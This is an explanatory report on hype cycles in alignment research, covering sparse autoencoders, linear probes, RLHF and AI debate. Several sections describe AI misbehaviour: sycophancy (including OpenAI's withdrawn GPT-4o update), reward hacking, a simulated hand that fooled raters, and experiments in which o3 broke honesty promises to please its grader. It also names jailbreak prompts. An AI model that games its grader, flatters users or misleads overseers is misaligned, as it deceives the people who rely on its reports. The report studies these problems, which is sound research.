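# Hype cycles around new alignment methods, from RLHF to sparse autoencoders

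## What counts as a hype cycle, and the terms the cases need

In AI alignment research, a hype cycle occurs when attention to a method and claims about it rise beyond what the evidence supports, and a later reassessment lowers both. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) divides the work into forward alignment, which acts through training and design, and backward alignment, which covers monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls.

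New methods matter because the existing ones leave known gaps. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, are still open problems. Training on human ratings and testing by simulated attack both deal with behaviour, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neither is robust to a model that behaves well in order to deceive. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A method that could read a model's aims directly would be very valuable, so early signs of one understandably attract wide interest.

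Six methods have gone through some version of the cycle since 2015. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who could not check the answer unaided. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for something like truth in a model's internal numbers without using labelled examples. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal numbers to change its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Studying a network's neurons one at a time is the oldest of the six methods.

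### Signs of a cycle

"Hype" is usually an accusation, so this report defines a hype cycle by five signs that an outsider can check: a striking first result, claims that go beyond the evidence, an influx of papers and people, tests against simpler methods, and finally more modest claims or a move to other work. According to *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), the consultancy Gartner has used a curve of roughly this shape for technologies in general since 1995.

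Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show all five. Two teams introduced them for language models in 2023, and the next year the AI company Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that talked about the Golden Gate constantly because Anthropic had turned up one dictionary item. The researcher agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the technique then became very popular, partly because an enthusiastic mentor, Neel Nanda, brought young researchers into the field. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind published a sober account. They describe the earlier hope that, with a little extra work, SAEs would make models "super interpretable". They had tested SAEs on a practical task, found that a much simpler method did better, and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

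An influx is the easiest sign to count. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) examined 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences. Papers with a language-model keyword nearly quadrupled, from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, while the total number of accepted papers grew by 63%. But language models are too broad a topic to show the rise of a single alignment method such as SAEs. Papers also appear months after researchers choose a subject, so a count can keep rising after enthusiasm has cooled.

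Whether claims outran the evidence is harder to settle, because the people who make the widest claims are often not the inventors. Willison (2024) relays the programmer Glyph's account of outsiders promoting a new AI technique as the path to "true" AI. A fair reading therefore separates a method's original paper from what others later said about it. The tests of a method can also be disputed. AxBench, a well-known comparison, was subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". The reply, mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), was titled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines".

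### Failure, smaller success and routine use

Reduced claims about a method are consistent with very different outcomes, including failure. A method has failed if it does not do the job its inventors proposed it for. Interpreting networks through neurons that respond to a single class of image comes close to failing in this sense. The approach looked promising, but *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, treats such neurons as a side effect of training that gave no workable way to interpret high-performing models.

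SAEs have been useful, though less than people hoped. The DeepMind team used them to find flaws in its own datasets and kept them in its toolkit. Its decision was a deprioritization, meaning that it chose to put less effort into the method without declaring it useless. In agarriga's view, colleagues who now say flatly that SAEs don't work have made an overcorrection, meaning a drop in effort or confidence larger than the negative evidence supports.

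RLHF became routine despite its known problems. It reached production scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as "fiddly", with reward hacking among its documented failures, but developers still use it. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a cornerstone of alignment after a model's initial training, in the same passage that lists its limitations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to that later stage of training, recommends rewards that a program can check wherever the task allows, and reserves reward models learned from human preferences for work such as open-ended helpfulness. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among the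 jobs of its paid workers.

Steering vectors took a similar path with less notice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's December 2025 strategy statement, lists steering among the simplest methods, to be tried before anything more elaborate. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic named steering vectors in 2026 as one way Claude Fable 5 might limit its help with building highly capable AI, a policy the company has since modified. Glyph's account allows for this outcome too, in which practitioners quietly keep using a technique after the grand claims about it have collapsed, though someone who followed only the excitement would think the technique had failed.

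### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers, typically thousands long, that the model computes at one layer while processing a piece of text. One can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. To find how strongly an activation points along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products.

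The easiest way to get a direction is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one activation from the other. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, the speaker says that doing this with a single pair of prompts succeeded where years of more ambitious reverse engineering had not.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that reads a property such as harmful intent from activations. Researchers collect harmful and harmless texts, record the activations, and fit one weight to each entry so that the weighted sum comes out high for the harmful texts and low for the rest. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the score of a text with *n* tokens as the average over its tokens:

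score = (1/*n*) × (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ)

Each **x** is the activation at one token, and **w** is the list of weights. They add a constant *b*, map the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and flag the text if that value exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose activations have three entries, training produced **w** = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and *b* = −1, and the threshold is 0.5. A one-token text with activation (2, −1, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Adding *b* gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe flags it. Another one-token text, with activation (0.5, 1, 1), scores 0.75 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.25. Adding *b* gives −0.75, and σ(−0.75) is about 0.32, so the probe doesn't flag it.

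If one token of the flagged kind appears among nine of the harmless kind, the average score falls to 0.425, the final figure falls to about 0.36, and the probe misses the harmful token. This dilution is a problem in long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues built a probe to prevent it by keeping the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues trace this distinction to the wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019.

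### Baselines, downstream tasks and out-of-distribution tests

A baseline is the simplest existing method for a task, which a new method must beat to be worth using. Linear probes often serve as baselines because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to take a weighted sum of them. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes, somewhat more elaborate than a plain linear one, matched a prompted language model at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Some baselines are cruder still, such as the random ones that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares with SAEs.

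The choice of baseline can decide the result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried SAEs in several settings where they expected an advantage. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same project, they admit that promising results misled them at first, and that the improvement disappeared each time they searched hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative finding more credible.

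A downstream task is a practical task that one can state without mentioning the method. Detecting harmful requests is a downstream task, but reconstructing activations accurately from a few dictionary items is not, since only someone who already cares about SAEs has a reason to want that. Smith and colleagues chose a downstream task because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE's dictionary against. They reasoned that a tool good enough for ambitious work later should make something new possible now. One can object that a method may need years of refinement before it beats anything, and the team itself thought its result was not enough to justify a change of course without similar findings from other groups.

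An out-of-distribution test uses data of a different kind from the training data. Smith and colleagues trained their probes on harmful and harmless requests, some of them wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Their out-of-distribution test used prompts from other collections and two jailbreaks left out of training, "evil confidant" and "Pliny". It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words of a dangerous question. Linear probes remained nearly perfect on this test, while probes built on SAEs did clearly worse than they had on data like their training data.

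Without such a test, a classifier can succeed by using irrelevant features of the text. The harmful and harmless prompts in that study came from separate collections with different formatting, so a probe could have told them apart by details such as a closing bracket. The team removed these differences before running its final comparison.

### The six methods by date

| Method | First result | Main reassessment | Status in late 2026 |
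|---|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 2015: neurons in a text network track quotes, brackets and line length | 2021: the apparent meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT changes with the dataset | Under study again |
| RLHF | 2017: human comparisons train simulated robots and game players | 2023: a survey sets out open problems and basic limits | Routine, alongside rewards that a program can check |
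| Debate | 2018: a proposal, with a small test on images of digits | 2022: debates do not help people answer hard reading questions | An active research topic again |
| CCS | 2022: a search without labels separates true from false answers | 2023: the search often finds other prominent features instead | Little used; labelled probes do the practical work |
| Steering vectors | 2023: an added direction changes a model's tone or topic | 2024: the effect varies widely from one input to the next | A standard research tool, with some use in products |
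| SAEs | 2023: dictionaries with readable items for small language models | 2025: SAE probes lose to linear probes at detecting harmful intent | In use for exploration; their wider value is in dispute |

By these dates, the time before a reassessment fell from six years for neurons and RLHF to one or two for the methods of 2022 and 2023. This doesn't show that the field has learned to check itself faster. Counted from InstructGPT, the gap for RLHF was only about a year. And a method from 2023 that needs six years to meet its decisive test could not be in the table yet, so the recent entries are bound to be the quick ones.

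### Hindsight and the choice of cases

After a method disappoints, its early weaknesses seem obvious. Forecasts made in advance help correct for this hindsight. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed four warning signs of a coming surge in a research topic using data up to 2021, then applied them to the surges of 2023 to 2025. The signs identified 63% of the surges, but only 27% of the topics they flagged went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of topics overall. Predicting popularity ought to be easier than predicting whether a popular method will work. Even after their own negative results, Smith and colleagues found it "extremely hard" to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from a fixable one. It is therefore fairer to judge an early claim by the evidence available when it was made.

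The second bias comes from picking cases because they rose and fell. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes through five lines of work, from pictures of what excites a neuron to SAEs, and concludes that none has stood the test of time. The disappointments are real, but the article includes no successes from the field and ends by recommending a rival approach that its writer works on. The six methods in the table have a milder form of the same problem. They can show how a cycle unfolds, but not how often new methods go through one, because they aren't a random sample of all the methods researchers have proposed.

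Such a list tends to miss linear probes. They date from 2016, met serious criticism about what their results meant, and never had a demonstration as famous as Golden Gate Claude. By January 2026, Google had deployed them in the public versions of Gemini.

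## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: promoted as alignment, then reassessed

RLHF reached products about four years before linear probes reached the public versions of Gemini, and with far more publicity. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and receives a numerical reward. RLHF was developed because, for many goals, nobody can write that reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula for success often rewards behaviour that fits the formula without satisfying the person who wrote it. But people can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one, even when they can't define or demonstrate a good one. RLHF learns a reward from those judgments and then trains the model to maximize it.

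### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and people rank them. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons as data.

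A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. The gap between the numbers for two answers gives the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

Here σ is the same function that turns a linear probe's score into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer *a* scores 3 and answer *b* scores 1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) = 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88, so the reward model predicts that people will choose *a* about 88% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

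Training lowers the reward model's loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the loss is about 0.13 if the person picks *a* and about 2.13 if the person picks *b*, so a surprising choice changes the network much more than an expected one. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 103 and 101 would give the same 88%. Because the absolute level of *r* is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

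The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the quantity to maximise is:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability the imitation-trained model gave it. The average of the logarithm over the answers from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that model has moved from the imitation-trained one. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. If an answer has become four times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β = 0.5 the penalty is about 0.69. An answer that scored 3 would then count for about 2.31.

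The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates people's judgment. It was trained on a limited set of answers, and a language model trained without the penalty will learn to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that such models often end up writing nonsense.

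### From backflips to InstructGPT

In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method did better than the standard algorithm on the driving game Enduro but never learned to clear the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which it was unclear how to write a reward, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

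Christiano and colleagues ran each human-feedback experiment only once, so small differences between tasks mean little. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of failure, which later became familiar. The paper presents the method as a step towards using reinforcement learning on complicated real-world tasks.

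InstructGPT applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, not to follow instructions. The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that if GPT-3 were asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

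The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where answers should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. When prompted to write toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better.

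RLHF also outperformed the obvious simpler method, a test that SAEs later failed. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only imitated human-written answers. However, InstructGPT had also been trained to produce answers that contractors preferred. Casper and colleagues point out that when human approval is used both to train a system and to evaluate it, the errors in training and evaluation will tend to coincide. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by hiring a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model hadn't simply learned the tastes of the first 40 people, but it could still have learned mistakes that most people make.

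### What OpenAI promised in 2022

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers on January 27, 2022. Its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes this as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. It credits RLHF with "significantly improving the alignment of general-purpose AI systems with human intentions", but also calls the models "far from fully aligned or fully safe".

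On the same day, Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that the company had made significant progress on the problem. Kahn described the problem as the difficulty of making an AI system do what people want, and explained that OpenAI cared about it because it hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most mental work at least as well as a person. Leike told Kahn that InstructGPT had not completely solved the problem. Neither Kahn nor Leike made a false claim, but the headline presented a product improvement as progress on a much larger problem.

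Because the word "alignment" is ambiguous, a reader who equated it with the control of superhuman AI could easily take away a far stronger claim than the InstructGPT paper contains. Ouyang and colleagues call GPT-3's original training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word is not the same as being helpful. They say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than human values more broadly.

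By August, OpenAI had described the limits of RLHF more fully. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) calls RLHF the main technique for aligning the company's released models, but says OpenAI did not expect it "to be sufficient to align AGI" because RLHF depends on people being able to judge the work. OpenAI warned that as models take on harder tasks, they might learn to tell evaluators "what they want to hear instead of telling them the truth". The company planned to keep RLHF as a component and add methods that help people judge, including debate.

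The boldest claim in that document was that OpenAI could probably build AI aligned well enough to advance alignment research substantially, even without fundamentally new ideas, and then hand most of the research to it. The evidence for this in 2022 was thin. InstructGPT showed that ratings could improve answers that people could check, but the plan depended on work that they couldn't easily check. OpenAI itself acknowledged that the least capable model that could help with the research might already be too dangerous to use without better alignment.

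The people who developed RLHF presented it as a first step and described its serious weaknesses in advance, but that didn't settle whether it was the right first step. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that many researchers were working on techniques that might succeed now but would predictably fail for superhuman systems. It put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people.

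### The charge that RLHF mainly sped up AI

Other critics thought RLHF worked too well commercially. They argued that it made language models pleasant to use, which brought in money and attention that sped up the development of dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, they said, RLHF had made little progress on the hard part of alignment.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020. He had always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But the more ambitious methods that interested him also depended on learning from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper problems. He saw showing that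 it could work as a way to get people to study those problems. He did not defend all work on RLHF, and told readers to reject "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

On the commercial charge, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF before long. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

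One commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. The commenter thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, convenient chat program and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought a version trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

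The commenters looked for a direct comparison between two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One user had tried to get interesting dialogue from the older model and found ChatGPT clearly better. But the two davinci models may also have differed in their other training data, so neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF. Another argument cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a product without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

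InstructGPT provides better evidence on part of the question. Its contractors preferred the RLHF model's answers to those of an equally large model trained by imitation in almost three out of four comparisons, so the method's commercial value is hard to dismiss. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. But these preferences don't show whether the public would have ignored a chatbot built by imitation alone, and that remains disputed.

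The sides moved closer once they put numbers on their claims. The commenter estimated total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. The same exchange included an estimate that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter still thought the $10 billion was especially harmful, since more of it would go directly towards AGI, and gave some probability to a much larger effect through competition between companies.

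The defence that others would have developed RLHF anyway is also awkward because, as a commenter observed, it removes the credit for RLHF along with the blame. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the harm, so the argument depends on what alignment researchers did with the extra time.

Critics also objected that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible symptoms. Christiano conceded that it can produce models that only appear to behave well. He replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that studying how a model misleads its overseers requires models under realistic oversight. He also thought that if RLHF didn't exist, companies would cover up the symptoms by cruder means. He accepted that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if the whole approach of training on human evaluations were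 unworkable, but he didn't agree that it was. He thought one weak point in the argument that it was unworkable was the claim that models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. He regarded that as an open empirical question, and thought the existing arguments made deception plausible but couldn't justify a probability of 90% over one of 50%.

### Limits that better feedback cannot remove

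The fullest critical review of RLHF appeared in July 2023, after ChatGPT had made the method famous. In it, Casper and colleagues separated the problems that better RLHF could address from fundamental ones, which could be overcome only by a method that is no longer RLHF. They described the boundary between the two as soft.

| Stage | Better RLHF could help | Needs another method or extra safeguards |
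|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Careless mistakes; unrepresentative or malicious raters | People cannot judge very difficult work; models can mislead them |
| Reward model | Reward models are costly to evaluate | One reward cannot represent people who disagree; strong training exploits its errors |
| Trained model | Answers become less varied; jailbreaks still work | A model can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards |

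Some of these problems follow from the form of the feedback. A comparison records which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. In an example from the review, one action is always worth 1 to the rater. Another is worth 10, but the rater recognises its value only 40% of the time and otherwise sees it as worth 0. The second action has an average perceived value of 4, yet it loses six comparisons out of ten, so a reward model that learns only which option wins will favour the first, even though it is worse.

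Another difficulty is that people disagree. In the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, contractors and researchers agreed with one another only 63% to 77% of the time. The usual formula treats disagreement as noise, so the majority's view prevails even when the minority has a stable preference. Ouyang and colleagues had already acknowledged that no single model could suit everyone, and suggested training models that different groups could adjust.

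The most important limit for alignment is people's ability to judge a model's output. The review cites an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. It also describes a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Because the raters saw only a flat image, the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it only seemed to reach it.

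Casper and colleagues called RLHF useful and did not recommend giving it up. They argued for using several layers of protection with different weaknesses. They also accepted that many of the problems they listed affect machine learning generally, which makes the list a weaker case against RLHF in particular. An alternative would have to do better on the same problems, and the review doesn't test one.

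### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. RLHF can cause it without raters intending it. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the trained model agrees more often. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much even on simple questions, and suspected that this came from their own instruction to raters to reward humility.

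*Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the criticism that RLHF reinforces whatever makes a person press the "approve" button, even if that means deceiving them. Casper and colleagues noted that models show sycophancy before any RLHF and that RLHF can amplify it in some cases, but they said it was unclear how much RLHF is to blame.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. The update combined several changes, so this diagnosis did not come from a controlled test.

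The episode partly supports both sides. It closely fits the warning that OpenAI itself had issued in August 2022. But users noticed the flattery almost at once, and OpenAI quickly ended it by restoring the previous version of the model. This recovery doesn't show that better feedback would cure sycophancy, because a misleading answer that raters can't recognise would not prompt such complaints.

### Models that act on what the grader rewards

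By 2026, much of the reinforcement learning behind leading models used automated graders, such as programs that check code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied the risk of reward-seeking, in which a model might learn to predict its grader's judgment and aim for that instead of what its developers wanted. RLHF shares this risk, since the paper's definition of a grader covers RLHF reward models as well as programs and monitors.

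Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

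A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hadn't made it less honest. The belief that honesty would earn reward changed its behaviour.

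Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 tended to follow the grader's preferences over other people's more than earlier versions did, though the strength of the trend varied. When neither party was a grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little. In gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

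These experiments used a capabilities training run without safety training, so they don't establish how often the released o3 or any RLHF-trained chatbot behaves this way. They do make training on more examples of good behaviour look less promising as a fix, because a model that has learned to follow the grader may only learn what the grader rewards in those examples. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models get better at recognising how people evaluate them.

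### How far the claims have narrowed

Judgements of current behaviour and future risk can differ considerably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) judged most large language models of the time "pretty well aligned". People could still check the models' actions by reading the record of their work. Some models had behaved well in training for the wrong reasons, but they hid this badly, and the motive often appeared in their written reasoning.

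Hubinger expected both advantages to fade. Models would do work too complicated for people to check, and more capable models would be better at hiding bad aims. He worried most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering influence and resources helps a model succeed. Two years earlier he had given it a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in 2025 he thought companies had barely begun such training. Leike similarly said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman.

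Developers still use RLHF despite the criticism, now alongside rewards that a program can check. At least among its inventors, the claims for RLHF narrowed less than this history might suggest. OpenAI had already written in August 2022 that RLHF depends on people being able to judge the work, and Hubinger's assessment three years later rests on the same condition. The interpretation of good ratings changed more. InstructGPT's ratings showed that people liked its answers, and many readers could take that as a sign that the model had acquired the right aims. After the o3 experiments, that inference needs separate evidence, even on tasks where the grader makes no mistakes.

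## Debate between AI systems: early promise, poor human results and a return

RLHF breaks down on questions that a person could not judge alone. For these questions, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A person who knows less than either system decides which one gave more true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and both are trained to get better at winning.

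The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best way to win should be to tell the truth, because the opponent can attack a false statement. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, in which each statement answers the one before. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the way that line ends is evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves in the board game Go can still count the score at the end of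 a game between two professionals.

Debate in this sense is a training method, and the trained system can answer questions without an opponent. Most experiments before 2026 instead staged debates between people or existing models and checked whether the judge became more accurate, which is easier to test.

### What a weak judge could check in theory

The theoretical case replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. It can settle harder ones if given a solution to check, just as it is easier to check a completed sudoku than to solve one. Irving and colleagues proved that if two perfect debaters argue before the program, over a number of turns that may also grow polynomially, it can settle every question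 in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the work takes exponentially long.

Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She has to split her count, and says that there are 15 primes from 1 to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The upper half contains only 10, so Bob challenges that half and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 57, which Alice must call prime. The judge only has to notice that 57 is 3 × 19. Counting the primes up to a billion would take only about 30 splits.

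Irving and colleagues called this an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. People tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, and the paper lists this among the reasons debate might fail.

Their only formal experiment used pictures, because the language models of 2018 were too weak to hold a debate. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection by looking at a few pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing real pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar was credited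 with a win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest program's wins fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. Part of the improvement over random pixels may come simply from having someone choose informative ones. Debaters also could not fake a pixel, while many statements in an argument about history or software are hard to check.

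### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people on physics questions and reported the results in 2020. Dishonest debaters were evasive, or made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team found rules that dealt with these tricks. But *Debate update* also described a problem that the team could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

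A version of their example concerns a very large number *N* that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that *N* is itself prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, which are far harder to find. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. She is wrong about only one range, and Bob, who has to pick one to challenge, can only guess which. Alice divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and then does so once more.

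Three rounds of splitting create 1,000 possible endings, and Alice's statement is false in only one of them. In the other 999, the judge finds her last statement correct and has no reason to doubt her. Bob can protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say that about any long and honest argument. If the judge checks 100 of the 1,000 endings at random, he has a 10% chance of finding the mistake. Checking all of them would work, but then the debate would save no effort.

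Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find. They were more worried about the physics debates, because as far as they could tell, a debater could construct an equally obscure argument for every physics question they had studied. The dishonest debater picks a supporting statement that would be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. After repeating this many times, the debater has either reached a true statement or collected enough plausible false ones to support almost anything.

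They called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They now thought that a judge could trust a conclusion only if the debaters had enough computing power to verify the argument for it. Questions with such arguments form a much smaller class than PSPACE, though the arguments might still be far too long for a person to read. An argument that is short for an expert can also become enormously long when spelled out for everyone else. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI, where a computation may be too long even for the AI to write out in a form people can judge.

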